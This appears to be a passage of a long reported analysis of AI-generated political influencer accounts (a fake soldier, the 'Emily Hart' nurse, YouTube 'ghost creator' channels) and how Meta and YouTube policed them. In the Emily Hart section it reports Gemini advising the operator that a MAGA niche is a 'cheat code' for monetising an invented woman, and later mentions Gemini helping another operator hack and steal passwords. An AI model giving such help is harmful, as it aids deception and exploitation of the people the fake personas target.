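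That left Meta's rules on conduct, such as the ban on misrepresenting an identity to deceive people. These rules could apply to cases that the other two approaches miss, such as a verified woman who hides behind a synthetic soldier, or a labeled avatar whose operator still cheats customers. But somebody has to look at what an account is doing, and on Instagram nobody did so effectively until the Foster account had a million followers.

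Copying OnlyFans by checking everyone's ID would be a drastic remedy for a social network. It would make anonymous avatar accounts much harder to run, but it would also end anonymity for whistleblowers and for people who don't want their employers to read their opinions.

Instagram has since moved closer to Fanvue's approach. In May it introduced an optional "AI creator" label. Notebookcheck reported that Instagram later renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and reserved it for accounts whose featured person is entirely synthetic. Instagram also said it would limit the reach of such accounts if they didn't disclose this. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* explains that the label applies to the identity behind the profile, while Meta's older labels apply to individual pictures and videos. The new label suits Foster's case better, since her followers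 were mistaken about who she was in every post. Still, an unlabeled Foster could presumably keep her account and existing followers, and lose only some of her reach.

### What anyone could see in the pictures

The most widely cited clue was the name tape on Foster's combat uniform, which read "JESSICA" where the Army puts a soldier's last name. Net Influencer reported that users of Reddit's military forum also noticed her in an Air Force uniform with the service's logo where her rank should have been. La Sicilia noted that she wore high heels in operational settings.

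Mistakes like these had appeared before. In June 2025, five months before the first Foster post, the National Guard's *Guard Identifies AI-Generated Fake Videos* (2025) warned the public about a synthetic soldier called Bob. His name tape read "Bob", and his uniform had gibberish where "U.S. Army" should have been.

Other clues required no knowledge of uniforms. The account showed Foster speaking at a "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of the Board of Peace, the body Trump created to mediate in Gaza. It also showed her at a Super Bowl with the Kansas City Chiefs playing, although the Daily Beast pointed out that the team had missed the playoffs. She appeared with Trump at least six times in under three months, and also with Putin, Zelensky, Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. An ordinary soldier who had met all of them would be one of the most famous people in the Army. According to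 Politis, the Post found no public record of her service, and a military spokesperson couldn't find one either.

That last check takes a phone call, but a reviewer could do the rest in a few minutes. The account gained between 9,000 and 10,500 followers a day on average, depending on which start date is right. Growth is usually uneven, but at a steady pace the account would have passed 100,000 followers in less than two weeks. If a person at Meta had looked at the profile then, they would have had good reason to ask the operator for proof of identity, and Instagram could have acted about three months earlier. Few accounts grow that fast, so Meta should be able to afford to check those that do, and a real soldier with 100,000 followers could easily pass.

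Such a review would do much less about smaller accounts. PolitiFact's 11 soldier accounts had about 174,000 followers in total, an average of roughly 16,000, so a threshold of 100,000 followers would have missed most or all of them despite their millions of views. Counting views as well as followers would help. The visual clues are also likely to become less useful as image generators improve. Military Phony, a group that exposes false claims of military service, already finds that AI images can obscure the insignia it relies on, according to *AI MAGA Influencer, Service Member Scams Fuel 'Digital Stolen Valor' Rise* (2026), an article on Military.com. Account creators would find it harder to fix the implausible life story, because the meetings with famous people drew the audience.

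### A sales funnel or something worse

Joan Donovan, a Boston University researcher who studies media manipulation, warned that accounts like Foster's could be used for propaganda. Diaz saw the account as a sales funnel that used patriotism to attract conservative men and made money from them on OnlyFans. Tips on a single post there could exceed $100.

Diaz is probably right about what the operator wanted. The first post addressed straight men, the bio pointed to the paid page, and the Daily Beast counted seven Instagram posts that prominently showed the avatar's feet. None of the posts that reporters described included a call to vote.

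Even so, Kat Tenbarge, a journalist Diaz quotes, argued that Foster was already promoting Trump and glamorizing the military. The timing of some posts supports this. According to the Post, the account showed Foster walking on a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the American strikes on Iran. The operator may have chosen the war only because it was drawing attention, but followers still saw a cheerful soldier beside the president that day.

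Donovan was concerned that the operator of Foster's account, like those of the TikTok avatars, could sell it or turn it to politics. A million followers would have made it far more valuable. No one has reported that either happened before Instagram removed the account.

Eugene Volokh, an emeritus law professor at UCLA, told Military.com that the US Constitution generally protects people who falsely claim to be soldiers just to gain fame or influence. If they use the lie to get money, they can face lawsuits and even criminal charges. Platforms, by contrast, tend to treat covert influence operations as more serious than spam. If the Foster account had sold nothing and only praised the war, its operator would have been safer in court. The account might also have lasted longer on Instagram, since the OnlyFans link was part of the reason it drew news coverage.

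NDTV reported that other accounts with the same images appeared soon after the account was removed. On 4 October, *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) described content mills producing thousands of patriotic reels about the war with Iran.

On 1 November, two days before the midterms, an X account called "Anna Blackwell" posted a picture of a woman in Army uniform with Trump's entourage and called it an honor to stand beside him. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the picture was AI-generated and that the account appeared to be reusing some of Foster's images. The woman's skirt was too short for the uniform, and her shoes were the wrong color. X's information page showed that the account was based in Nigeria and had changed its username seven times since July.

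## The "Emily Hart" nurse account on Instagram and Facebook

No reporter has named the operator of the Foster account, but the man behind a smaller, similar account, which showed a Trump-supporting nurse called Emily Hart, has talked about it at length. He is a 22-year-old medical student in northern India who uses the pseudonym Sam because he worries that the story could end his medical career or his chance to emigrate. EJ Dickson reported the story in WIRED on 21 April 2026, and Sam also gave an interview for *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, a podcast by the California public broadcaster KQED. A congressional letter later cited the case.

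Most of the evidence about the account comes from Sam's own statements. WIRED saw some of the posts and a transcript of his conversation with Gemini, Google's chatbot, but Instagram had banned the account about two months before the article came out.

### How a medical student arrived at a MAGA nurse

Sam wanted money for travel, protein powder and a possible move to the United States. He told KQED that student jobs in India pay so little that working four hours a day would earn him about $100 a month. He had already tried selling study notes and making AI clips of the video game Roblox. Then he saw an Instagram account of a blonde soldier who posed with Donald Trump. He could tell she was AI-generated, and she had an enormous audience. KQED doesn't name her, but she sounds a lot like Jessica Foster, whose account started only weeks before his.

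His first persona was an Indian woman. He said Google's image generator made her look fake and that Indian men didn't spend money as freely as Americans, who tip. Generic pictures of attractive women didn't do much better, so he asked Gemini for advice.

The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer says ‘super dumb’* (2026) quotes part of Gemini's answer: "If you create a generic 'hot girl,' you're competing with a million other models." The student had listed several options for making his model stand out, and Gemini recommended the "MAGA/conservative niche". According to ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), Gemini called this niche a "cheat code" because the conservative audience, especially older American men, "often has higher disposable income and is more loyal".

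Google replied that Gemini is designed to answer requests without conveying a particular set of beliefs. It added that in WIRED's examples, Sam had asked how to reach an audience with specific political beliefs, and Gemini had answered accordingly. This doesn't quite match The Independent's description, in which Sam asked how to make a model more appealing and Gemini picked the politics. Google could still be right if "MAGA" was one of the options Sam typed in, but the quoted parts of the transcript don't show whether it was.

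Google's defense also doesn't address the more worrying part, which is that Gemini didn't need any political leaning to give this advice. The advice was about who has money and who stays loyal. It would be ordinary marketing help for someone selling fishing rods, but this user was marketing a woman who didn't exist.

Sam might have targeted Trump supporters even without it. He told KQED that when Hart's profile was still fairly generic, its first four or five private messages came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies.

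Gemini also supplied the name and the basic character, a nurse from Buffalo living in New York City. Sam worked out the rest by trial and error. The software had trouble with eyes and hair, so he put Hart in sunglasses, even indoors and at night, and in a red MAGA cap, which also appealed to her audience. He also made short videos in which a swimsuit picture flashed by too fast to see. Viewers replayed them four or five times to catch it, and Instagram's recommendation system apparently counted the replays as a sign of quality. Sam said this raised a typical video's views from a few hundred to between 10,000 and 50,000.

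Sam's captions opposed abortion, immigration and gun control, though he held none of these views. He called the method "rage bait" because angry comments from liberals helped spread the posts.

### Followers, views and money

Sam spent between 30 minutes and an hour a day on Hart. ThePrint puts his income at a few thousand dollars a month, while Dickson, in a post that The Daily Dot reproduced, called it "just a few grand". The two accounts are close, since the Instagram account lasted two months at most. At $3,000 a month, he would have earned between $100 and $200 an hour, compared with less than a dollar an hour in the student jobs he had turned down.

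Sam made his money from MAGA-themed T-shirts and from the subscription site Fanvue, where he sold explicit pictures of Hart. He made the pictures with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because Gemini blocks such images. Subscribers tipped him $10 or $20 just for answering their messages.

The audience figures are less reliable. ThePrint reports more than 10,000 Instagram followers within a month. Sam told KQED that he needed three weeks to reach the first thousand, then reached 14,000 or 15,000 in a week, with 20 million views. But The Daily Beast's *Scammer Dupes ‘Dumb’ MAGA Men With AI Model* quotes him as saying that every video was getting three million or five million views. Sam was making new content every day, and seven videos with three million views each would have passed 20 million. Probably a few popular videos brought in most of the views and he remembers those best.

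One user on X objected that the account had only 3,800 followers and a few hundred likes per post. The user was reacting to an article published two months after the Instagram ban, so they may have been looking at Hart's Facebook page or a copycat. Meta doesn't appear to have released the real numbers.

### The liberal version

Sam also tried a liberal persona, a woman with dyed red hair and a nose ring, holding a coffee cup in a fashionable part of Brooklyn, but it did not succeed. Sam told WIRED that Democrats recognize AI slop and mostly ignore it, while Trump's supporters were "super dumb people" who fell for it.

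This operator's description of one failed attempt is weak evidence about either party's voters. Dickson told KQED that the liberal character was less developed than Hart. Sam had also spent weeks adjusting Hart to suit her audience. An account's success can depend on a few videos going viral, so a second account could easily have failed regardless of its politics.

Sam's own story also undercuts his explanation. He said a few Fanvue subscribers wrote that they thought Hart was AI-generated but would support her anyway because she supported Trump, so they hadn't been fooled. Dickson more convincingly points to online MAGA culture's strong visual style, with its caps, flags and pickup trucks, which an image generator can easily reproduce. She added that liberals can be duped too, and the million views for the fake Jack Smith videos suggest she is right.

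### Banned on Instagram, still up on Facebook

Sam began posting as Hart in January, and Instagram banned the account in February for what WIRED reported as "fraudulent" activity. As far as anyone has reported, no journalist had asked Meta about Hart by then, so Meta acted on its own. The account had perhaps 15,000 followers, while Foster's was still growing toward a million.

The cause of the ban is unclear. Other users may have reported Hart, or Meta's systems may have reacted to the link to a site selling explicit pictures, or to logins from India on an account presented as an American nurse's. KQED's host mentions accusations that Sam was a scammer, but says they came after the ban. Meta's statement in The Independent's article is about AI labels in general and doesn't mention Hart.

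Sam may not know the reason either. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, has complained that Meta often disables accounts without explanation. According to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026), he wrote that users often can't appeal, or find the process opaque.

Hart's Facebook page stayed up between seven and eleven weeks longer than the Instagram account. Dickson noted on 21 April that it was still there, and The Independent reported a day later that it appeared to be gone. The timing suggests that Meta removed it because of the publicity, but no source says who took it down. Sam also had good reason to delete it himself, since he wanted to stay anonymous and had gone back to his studies.

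The delay is odd because Facebook had more grounds to act. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* requires people on Facebook to use the name they go by in everyday life, and Sam did not go by Emily Hart. Sam had also set the profile's location to New Delhi by mistake. One man noticed but still believed Hart was real, asking her whether she had been to India and warning her that it wasn't safe for women.

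Nobody has explained why Meta missed the Facebook page. It may have had too few followers to attract complaints, or the problem may have been something Sam did only on Instagram. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that Meta banned one account without checking whether the same person had another. Because Meta owns both services, finding fraud on one was a good reason to search the other for the same name and face.

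### Which of Meta's rules fits

The word "fraudulent" points to Meta's *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* policy, which prohibits willful misrepresentation used either to defraud others or "to drive engagement". It is not obvious that Sam defrauded his customers. He told KQED that he informed paying subscribers that Hart was artificial before they spent too much, and people who ordered a T-shirt presumably got one. But Hart's Instagram followers received no such notice, and Sam misled them to win their attention, which the policy also prohibits.

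A narrower rule in the same policy seems to fit the Hart account even more closely. Meta's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* quotes a ban on content that "attempts to establish a fake persona" in order to scam people. The case concerned a video in which an AI-made version of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo recommended a game. Meta at first left the video up. The Oversight Board overruled that decision and told Meta to enforce the ban at scale by giving its reviewers signs to look for, such as a mismatch between sound and picture. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight celeb deepfake*, Meta had said it enforced the ban only when a case was escalated to specialist staff. If that was still the practice in February, an ordinary reviewer could not have used the ban against Hart.

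Meta's identity policy fits the Emily Hart account best. It prohibits accounts "created or used to deceive others", and a single invented nurse is enough to break it, even if Meta finds no victim, payment or second account.

Meta's policy on inauthentic behavior fits worst, because Meta applies it to networks. Sam ran Hart's accounts on two services and also tried a liberal woman persona, which failed. Read literally, the policy might treat these as a network, but nobody has reported that the accounts worked together. The policy also covers foreign interference, but a student selling pictures on his own bears little resemblance to that.

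The fraud and identity rules apply in much the same way whether an account's operator is foreign or American. Sam's location mattered mainly because it showed that Hart's story was false.

### If Hart had carried a label and sold nothing

An AI label would probably have protected Hart more than closing the shop. The closest comparison is a Facebook video from January in which an AI-generated Buddhist monk, apparently on a real peace march across the United States, describes the cold and asks for "warmth, love and prayers". The caption linked to a page with paid subscriptions. Meta's *Potentially Misleading AI Donation Campaign Video* (2026) says the company left the video up because the appeal wasn't urgent, the post had no payment details, and the uploader disclosed the use of AI in the profile and on the subscription page.

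By that reasoning, the Hart account could have sold T-shirts if its bio had included "AI-generated", although the link to explicit pictures might still have led Meta to penalize it. The comparison is limited because the monk case concerned one post, not a whole account, and Meta said the video had no connection to a time-sensitive event such as an election. The Oversight Board agreed in July to review Meta's decision, and in September its *Public Comments Portal* (2026) still listed the ruling as upcoming.

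Even if the unlabeled Hart account had sold nothing, it would still have broken the identity policy and fallen under the fraud policy's wording on engagement. It is less clear whether the account also broke the AI disclosure rule. The Daily Beast says its posts should have had labels, but Meta's statement in The Independent requires uploaders to disclose photorealistic video and realistic audio, and Sam mostly used still pictures. In practice, Meta would have had fewer reasons to look for fraud if the account had no paid links or customers.

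If the account had been labeled as AI-generated and sold nothing, Hart would have been an openly fictional character with opinions, and Meta would probably have had no grounds to ban her unless a post broke another rule. Sam would have had no reason to create such an account, but someone who wanted to spread those opinions would.

### What one operator can tell us about the others

Sam's case shows that someone can run an account like this purely for money. He posted pro-Trump messages every day though he thought Trump's supporters were fools, and he dropped his liberal character because nobody paid attention to her. This supports Daniel Schiff's view that many of the avatar accounts were commercial.

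His story also shows how unconnected people can end up with very similar accounts. He copied a format that was already working and then took a chatbot's advice on how to improve it. Other students looking for easy money could have seen the same soldier and received much the same advice. The format is also older than the current image generators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recalls that in 2024 photos of real European influencers turned up on fake MAGA accounts. So a blonde in a red cap on two accounts is poor evidence of a shared owner. (Sam's story does much less to explain the TikTok accounts that shared whole scripts and followed one another.)

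But we know about Sam because Dickson went looking for operators and Sam agreed to talk. By his own account he had a harmless motive, and a pseudonym protected him. A contractor working for a campaign or a foreign government would have good reason to refuse. Even if a tenth of the avatar accounts were run for such clients, the operators willing to give interviews would probably all be people like Sam.

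The security company Trend Micro described another operator with different aims, who ran a Telegram channel called "American Patriot" and used Gemini to rewrite the news in the cryptic style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. The same person also used Gemini to help with hacking and stealing passwords. Like Sam, this operator could work alone because AI did most of the writing.

Hart's captions did not show what kind of operator ran the account. A caption such as "Christ is king, abortion is murder, and all illegals must be deported" looks more like propaganda than an advertisement for T-shirts. An analyst who had only the posts could reasonably, but mistakenly, have guessed that a political group was behind them.

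## YouTube's avatar channels and the "ghost creator" network

In its April investigation, The New York Times reported on nine avatar accounts on YouTube, all found by Eric Nelson of Alethea. YouTube told Hsu it was reviewing the channels with political AI avatars and terminating those that violated its policies on spam and deceptive practices.

YouTube didn't say how many channels broke its rules, and no figure seems to have come out since. Alethea later wrote only that it had identified several YouTube accounts, and Hsu's article doesn't name them, so readers can't look up what happened. TikTok said it was removing the accounts it had reviewed, but YouTube promised to terminate only the channels that broke its rules, which could mean anywhere from none to all of the nine Alethea identified.

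YouTube gave more information in September, when it terminated 20 channels under the same policy. Those channels featured human actors reading scripts that AI appeared to have written, so the case helps clarify what YouTube had been objecting to.

### What YouTube counts as spam

In April YouTube was still using its older *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies*, which didn't mention AI. The rules most relevant to the avatars banned posting the same content repeatedly across one or more channels and "auto-generated content that computers post without regard for quality or viewer experience". A moderator could easily apply these rules to ten channels using one script. A single avatar with a new script every day was harder to act against, because the operator could reply that a person had picked each topic and watched each video before posting it.

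By July, YouTube had rewritten the policy and added the category on AI mass production. YouTube's example is many videos with the same background music, repetitive AI imagery and narration from AI-generated scripts, which is close to what the September channels did. Creators may still test new tools or post a few variations of a video. Another category, "malicious clickbait", covers titles and thumbnails that advertise something the video doesn't contain.

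None of YouTube's nine spam categories covers inventing a person. TikTok has a rule against fake personas and Meta has an identity policy, but a YouTube channel fronted by an invented Trump voter may not count as spam if its videos are varied and their titles are accurate.

For some violations, YouTube issues a warning first and then strikes. Three strikes within 90 days can end a channel, but YouTube can also terminate one without a prior warning or strikes.

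Outsiders often can't tell why YouTube labeled a channel spam. In April YouTube terminated a channel of Lego-themed animations that mocked Trump and the American war effort against Iran. They were made by Explosive Media, a pro-Iran group reportedly aligned with the country's Revolutionary Guard. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *YouTube removes pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos* (2026), YouTube cited its spam policy without specifying the violation. YouTube's published totals don't help either, because its spam count now includes some terminations for deceptive practices that it used to count as misinformation. So the spam label doesn't rule out a political operation, and YouTube, unlike TikTok, didn't tell the Times that it had found no sign of one.

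### Losing the ad money

YouTube has separate rules for which channels get paid. Creators must join the YouTube Partner Program to receive a share of advertising revenue. YouTube judges their channels as a whole, based on factors such as the main theme and the most viewed videos.

In July YouTube split its vague "inauthentic content" category into three more specific ones. It called this a clarification, and a spokesperson said in Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) that it was "not a new policy". The first category is generic or repetitive content, and the second is "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, such as videos that use a formula to manipulate viewers' emotions. Both apply whether or not a creator used AI. The third is the only one specifically about synthetic people, and it denies income to channels that use AI personas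 to deliver information on sensitive topics.

It is unclear whether that third category covers the pro-Trump avatars. YouTube lists politics among the sensitive topics, but its examples are an AI doctor, AI podcast hosts who give investment tips and AI personas who interpret the law. Net Influencer's *YouTube's Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content* reports that Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, named finance, law and health care when he explained the category in a video. The written rule also mentions content that "presents itself as a human expert". An avatar who reads out political news might be offering expertise, but a woman at a racetrack who says that Trump supporters have just made a friend isn't.

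Losing income is a much lighter penalty than termination, which removes the channel and its audience. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* notes that a demonetized channel's videos can stay on YouTube if they follow the platform's general rules. The channel also keeps its subscribers, and its owner has 21 days to appeal and can reapply after 90 days.

YouTube first cut off the income of Screen Culture and KH Studio, two channels that posted fake AI movie trailers. The channels made corrections and got back into the Partner Program. They then returned to spam and misleading titles, a YouTube spokesperson said in TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers*, and YouTube terminated them. By then, they had well over a billion views combined.

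The lighter penalty only works on people who depend on YouTube's ad revenue, and it could put them out of business. It would have made little difference to someone like Sam, who earned his money from T-shirts and Fanvue subscriptions, and none to a contractor whose political client paid by the view.

### The "news" channels of August

The first big YouTube story of the summer was about channels of that last kind. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, 2026), published by the news site Semafor on 2 August, described AI-made videos about economic collapse in Democratic-run states. The videos reported that Costco was closing its stores and that GM and Ford were shutting plants in California, where neither company has had a factory for decades.

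In January, Trump posted two clips that claimed Walmart was closing hundreds of California stores. Both came from one of these channels, @MeganWright62. CNN debunked the claim that month (Stan, 2026, *AI "news" channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*).

Another channel, New York Reports, started the year with an AI avatar and later switched to narration over stock footage. Its video about Wells Fargo leaving California for Florida had nearly 300,000 views when Tani looked at it. It combined unrelated stories, including one about a branch closing in Iowa. A video about JPMorgan leaving New York "for good" got 200,000 views, though the bank still has its headquarters in the city, and one about Target closing all its New York stores got 90,000.

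Tani sent New York Reports, Pump Scope, Tax Exodus and similar channels to YouTube on a Friday. By the time the article ran on Sunday, YouTube had removed them for spam, citing its rule against using automated tools or AI to mass-produce repetitive videos.

The office of California Governor Gavin Newsom told Tani that it had worked with YouTube since January to identify more than 700 accounts, which YouTube then removed through its "likeness protection" program. The program looks for videos that use a participant's face and lets that person request their removal. It is a sensible tool against deepfakes of Newsom, but it can't address videos of an invented Trump supporter, because there is no real person to make the request.

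### A presenter for $26

Jeremy Carrasco and Mason Broxham run Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content. They noticed that Tani's August article had missed about a dozen related channels, which used similar scripts and music but put real people on camera. A month later, in *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) traced a network of such channels, with more than 45 million views, to a company called Virelox and its young co-founder, Caleb Chan.

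A typical video shows "William", a middle-aged man at his kitchen table, saying that Taylor Swift has set off a celebrity exodus from New York under its Democratic mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The video quickly passed 474,000 views. William is Frank George, an actor who has also advertised a meat thermometer and an ear-cleaning device.

Chan called people like George "ghost creators". In his original version of the business, a client hired Virelox to promote a product, and Virelox set up channels in popular formats and paid presenters to read scripts on them. He credited this method with publicizing Cluely, an AI app that assists users during job interviews. He said he was creating two channels a day on average, with "heavy emphasis on the AI part", and in April he claimed to have 106 YouTube accounts running. (Nobody has audited these numbers, and he was advertising.)

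More recently he had found that videos attacking progressive politicians did well. The money here seems to have come from YouTube's ads. Tani estimates that a small company with this many viral videos could make tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. Virelox offered presenters $26 per video in one casting call, and in another it wanted each video within 24 hours, shot on the presenter's own camera. If the presenter was paid $26 for a video that got 474,000 views, the fee was about five cents per thousand views.

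Still, $26 is roughly nine to 26 times what a synthetic post cost in Lakhani's estimate. Carrasco and Broxham think there were two reasons to pay it. Video models still struggle to produce a convincing person talking straight to the camera for minutes at a time, and a real face doesn't set off YouTube's AI labels. In a fact-check of similar videos about western Canadian separatism, Calgary Journal (2025) reported a third reason, that real presenters would bring in more subscriptions because people were getting "tired of all the AI".

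People published partisan clickbait for profit before these AI tools existed. DFRLab's *Inauthentic YouTube channels spam partisan content from fringe sites* earlier described pro-Trump channels that used several tactics to avoid spam detection and appeared to be run for profit. AI has mainly made the scripts cheaper.

### How the researchers linked the channels

The first clues were repeated phrases. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", and five opened and closed their videos with the same lines. This evidence is weaker than it looks because two strangers who ask the same chatbot for a political monologue may well get the same stock phrases. Ten of the channels also used the same piece of ominous music as Chan's own geopolitics channel, though anyone can reuse a soundtrack.

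According to The Next Web's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*, Riddance analyzed 622 transcripts and found that the Omar and Julian channels aimed at Americans shared 304 script segments. Chance or a shared chatbot is unlikely to explain that much overlap.

The operators also made mistakes that are hard to explain unless the channels had shared management. An unlisted video of "Omar" appeared in the feed of Julian News Report, whose host once called himself Omar in a caption. William's links page led to a different presenter's channel. After Semafor contacted the company, the personas' websites all went offline on the afternoon of 25 August.

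The best evidence came from people involved and a poorly secured web dashboard. Riddance identified Omar as Kareem Maize, who sells his services as a spokesperson on the freelance site Fiverr. Maize told Tani that the channels were his own and expressed his views as a "libertarian socialist", though his videos attacked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. George told Tani that he was paid through a broker, which he named as "Casgains", the name of another of Chan's companies. Tani also found a Casgains dashboard through a Google search. It tracked the William, Omar, Julian and Victoria Foster channels, among others, under the label "anti-Dem".

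This is far more than anyone has established about the TikTok avatars, largely because the YouTube channels used human presenters. George had a public portfolio and could answer a message, while the woman in the wheelchair has no Fiverr page or broker to contact. Hiring people may have helped Chan with YouTube's AI labels, but it made the business much easier for a reporter to trace.

Chan told Tani that Virelox was an independent publisher with more than 50 staff and no political or paid clients, and that it used no deepfake avatars, AI news anchors or spam bots. His posts about Cluely contradict his denial of paid clients, unless he had dropped that work by then. After the terminations, he confirmed the details of the reporting but called it a "hit piece" and presented himself as exposing "hypocritical socialists".

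Chan may partly mean what he says. The presenter "Felmon" is rather poor evidence against his sincerity. Felmon spent months attacking Trump, then reappeared within weeks on New York Reports as a Trump supporter. That is good evidence that Felmon himself was insincere, but an actor for hire can work for two employers with different politics. Chan denied any connection with New York Reports, and neither that channel nor Felmon's earlier one is among those Tani lists from the dashboard.

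### Whether AI mattered to the verdict

On 3 September, the day after Tani's article, YouTube announced that it had terminated 20 channels for violating its spam policies. The article had referred to 13 of them, and the other seven were related channels. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026) reported that some of the channels displayed a notice about YouTube's rules, while others looked as though their owners had deleted or emptied them first.

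YouTube had also cited spam when it terminated avatar channels in April, so its definition of spam can't depend on whether the presenter is real or synthetic. New York Reports had tried an avatar, a narrator and finally a human presenter by the time YouTube closed it, again for spam. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) studied a network of 20 inauthentic channels promoting Alberta's secession from Canada and found human actors alongside AI avatars and voices, so a rule based on the type of presenter would have treated parts of the same network differently.

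AI may still have been relevant, because the actors' scripts were apparently machine-written and the example in the July policy includes AI-generated scripts. YouTube didn't say which part of the policy the 20 channels had broken, and other parts could have applied. The title of one William video suggested that Mamdani was panicking over hotel closures, but the video contained no such claim. That looks like clickbait under the policy, whether or not AI wrote it. In January 2025, YouTube had promised stricter enforcement against misleading titles, especially on subjects like elections and politics.

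The Next Web observes that YouTube punished the channels for spam rather than falsehood, which matches YouTube's stated reason. One odd consequence is that a title promising a false story breaks the clickbait rule only if the video fails to tell that story. A channel that announces the closure of a nonexistent Ford factory and then spends ten minutes describing the closure does not break that rule.

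Political campaigns have created something close to a network without AI, which would be a cleaner test. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some political efforts hire firms that pay little-known creators to post hundreds of nearly identical videos. One woman promoted Tom Steyer in dozens of videos during California's primary, then appeared weeks later on another account complaining about the cost of living "here in Michigan". Those videos misled viewers about as badly as William's did.

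YouTube's older policy would have easily caught this if the firm had posted the same content across several YouTube channels, because it applied regardless of how the videos were made. The July version makes AI matter more, at least on paper, by tying mass production to "automated tools or AI". YouTube says its list of examples is incomplete, so it could still act against fifty people reading one human-written script, but the policy covers that case less clearly than before.

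YouTube's rules on sameness may also catch people who never used AI. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported that creators who make their own videos but don't show their faces complained that YouTube's crackdown was penalizing them too. YouTube had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views in that crackdown.

The spam rule seems to mainly target volume and repetition, which are usually produced with AI. Whether the presenter is human or AI-generated matters more for income. A channel whose avatar discusses politics may lose its ad revenue under the rule on AI personas, even if its videos are original, and its operator has to disclose that the avatar is synthetic. Using a human actor avoids both problems, an advantage Chan had until someone looked at all the channels together.

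### Thirteen named, seven related

YouTube closed seven channels that weren't in the article, roughly a third of its terminations, so it did more than work through the reporter's list. It may have found them with evidence that only YouTube has, such as shared log-ins or a common account for receiving ad payments, or it may have just followed the links that the personas had posted to one another's pages, which anyone could have done.

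The ratio can't be turned into a detection rate, because nobody knows how many related channels there were. If Chan had 106 accounts in April and they were all still running, YouTube closed fewer than a fifth of them. But the 106 figure came from a sales pitch, and many of the accounts may have promoted apps without breaking any rule. The seven could equally have been all that was left.

Another of Chan's boasts suggests that YouTube was catching more than it got credit for. "I lost 95% of my channels in January," he wrote on X, to show how little the loss had hurt him. If YouTube removed them, it had taken down nearly his whole business months before the press took an interest, and he had rebuilt it by spring. That would make detection a smaller problem than keeping the same person from coming back.

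August is a better test of what YouTube noticed by itself. Riddance had been following the network since at least June, using public videos. At the start of August, YouTube closed New York Reports, where Felmon had been presenting. He had also fronted Felmon's Talk Show, a channel that William's page of links pointed to. Yet William was still posting that month, and his Taylor Swift video reached 474,000 viewers. YouTube may have closed the channels on Tani's list and looked no further, or it may have looked and found no common owner, as one would expect if Chan's denial is true.

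A British case from December 2025 is harder to excuse. The nonprofit Reset Tech found a set of channels that used AI-written scripts and British-accented narrators to spread fabrications about the prime minister, Keir Starmer. The channels had published more than 56,000 videos and drawn nearly 1.2 billion views in a year, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools enable large-scale monetisation of political misinformation in the UK*. YouTube removed them all for spam after it was told about them. Its spokesperson said that it enforced its policies "regardless of political viewpoint", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO finds 420 YouTube channels allegedly spreading political misinformation across Europe* (2025). The removal of the anti-Trump Lego channel is consistent with that claim. But YouTube needed outside help to find channels with more than 56,000 videos, so it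 has little chance of detecting a network of nine avatars.

Five days before the midterms, reports appeared that YouTube was testing a gentler approach to spam. *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a process that gives some channels facing termination 30 days to fix or delete the offending videos instead. *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026) added that creators can also delete everything they have ever posted and keep their subscribers, channel name and right to earn money.

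This offer is reasonable for a human creator whom the spam filter has wrongly flagged. YouTube limits it to certain channels and violations, so a network like Chan's might not qualify. But an operator who did qualify could delete a year of videos about Mamdani and start posting to the same audience the next day, on any subject.

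## Why the accounts carried no AI label

TikTok and YouTube treated the avatars as spam, and neither company's statement to the Times mentioned a simpler violation. In April 2026, TikTok, Meta and YouTube all required creators to disclose realistic AI video, and all three could add a label themselves if the creator didn't. Yet the accounts that Hsu described did not identify themselves as AI-generated. (That describes accounts, so a few individual posts may have had labels.)

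Only Meta addressed labels in its reply. It told the Times that AI-generated content can be challenging to identify, especially as the technology evolves. That is a fair point about videos that carry no trace of their origin, but many AI files do carry one, and in independent tests, platforms overlooked plenty of those too.

### How a label gets onto a post

The simplest way for a video to get an AI label is for its creator to disclose the use of AI. YouTube's upload form, for example, has a question about "AI use", and a creator who answers yes gets a label. The operator of an avatar account has a reason to answer no, because the label would suggest to viewers that the influencer isn't a real person.

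Content Credentials let a platform identify AI-generated video without relying on the uploader's honesty. When someone generates a video, the AI tool writes a record into the file's metadata, which is descriptive data stored with the picture and sound. The record names the tool and has a digital signature that lets a platform check whether anyone has changed it, but the whole record can still be lost. Some tools instead write a plain tag called Digital Source Type, from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

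An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound, so it is harder to lose, but a platform needs the right detector to find it. TikTok said in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) that it would start adding watermarks only it could read to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrived with Content Credentials. A video made with another company's tool would therefore get no watermark from TikTok if it had lost its credentials before upload.

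Finally, a platform can run software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) announced such a system in May, the month after the Times article. If a creator hasn't said whether a video used AI and the system detects significant use of photorealistic AI, YouTube adds the label.

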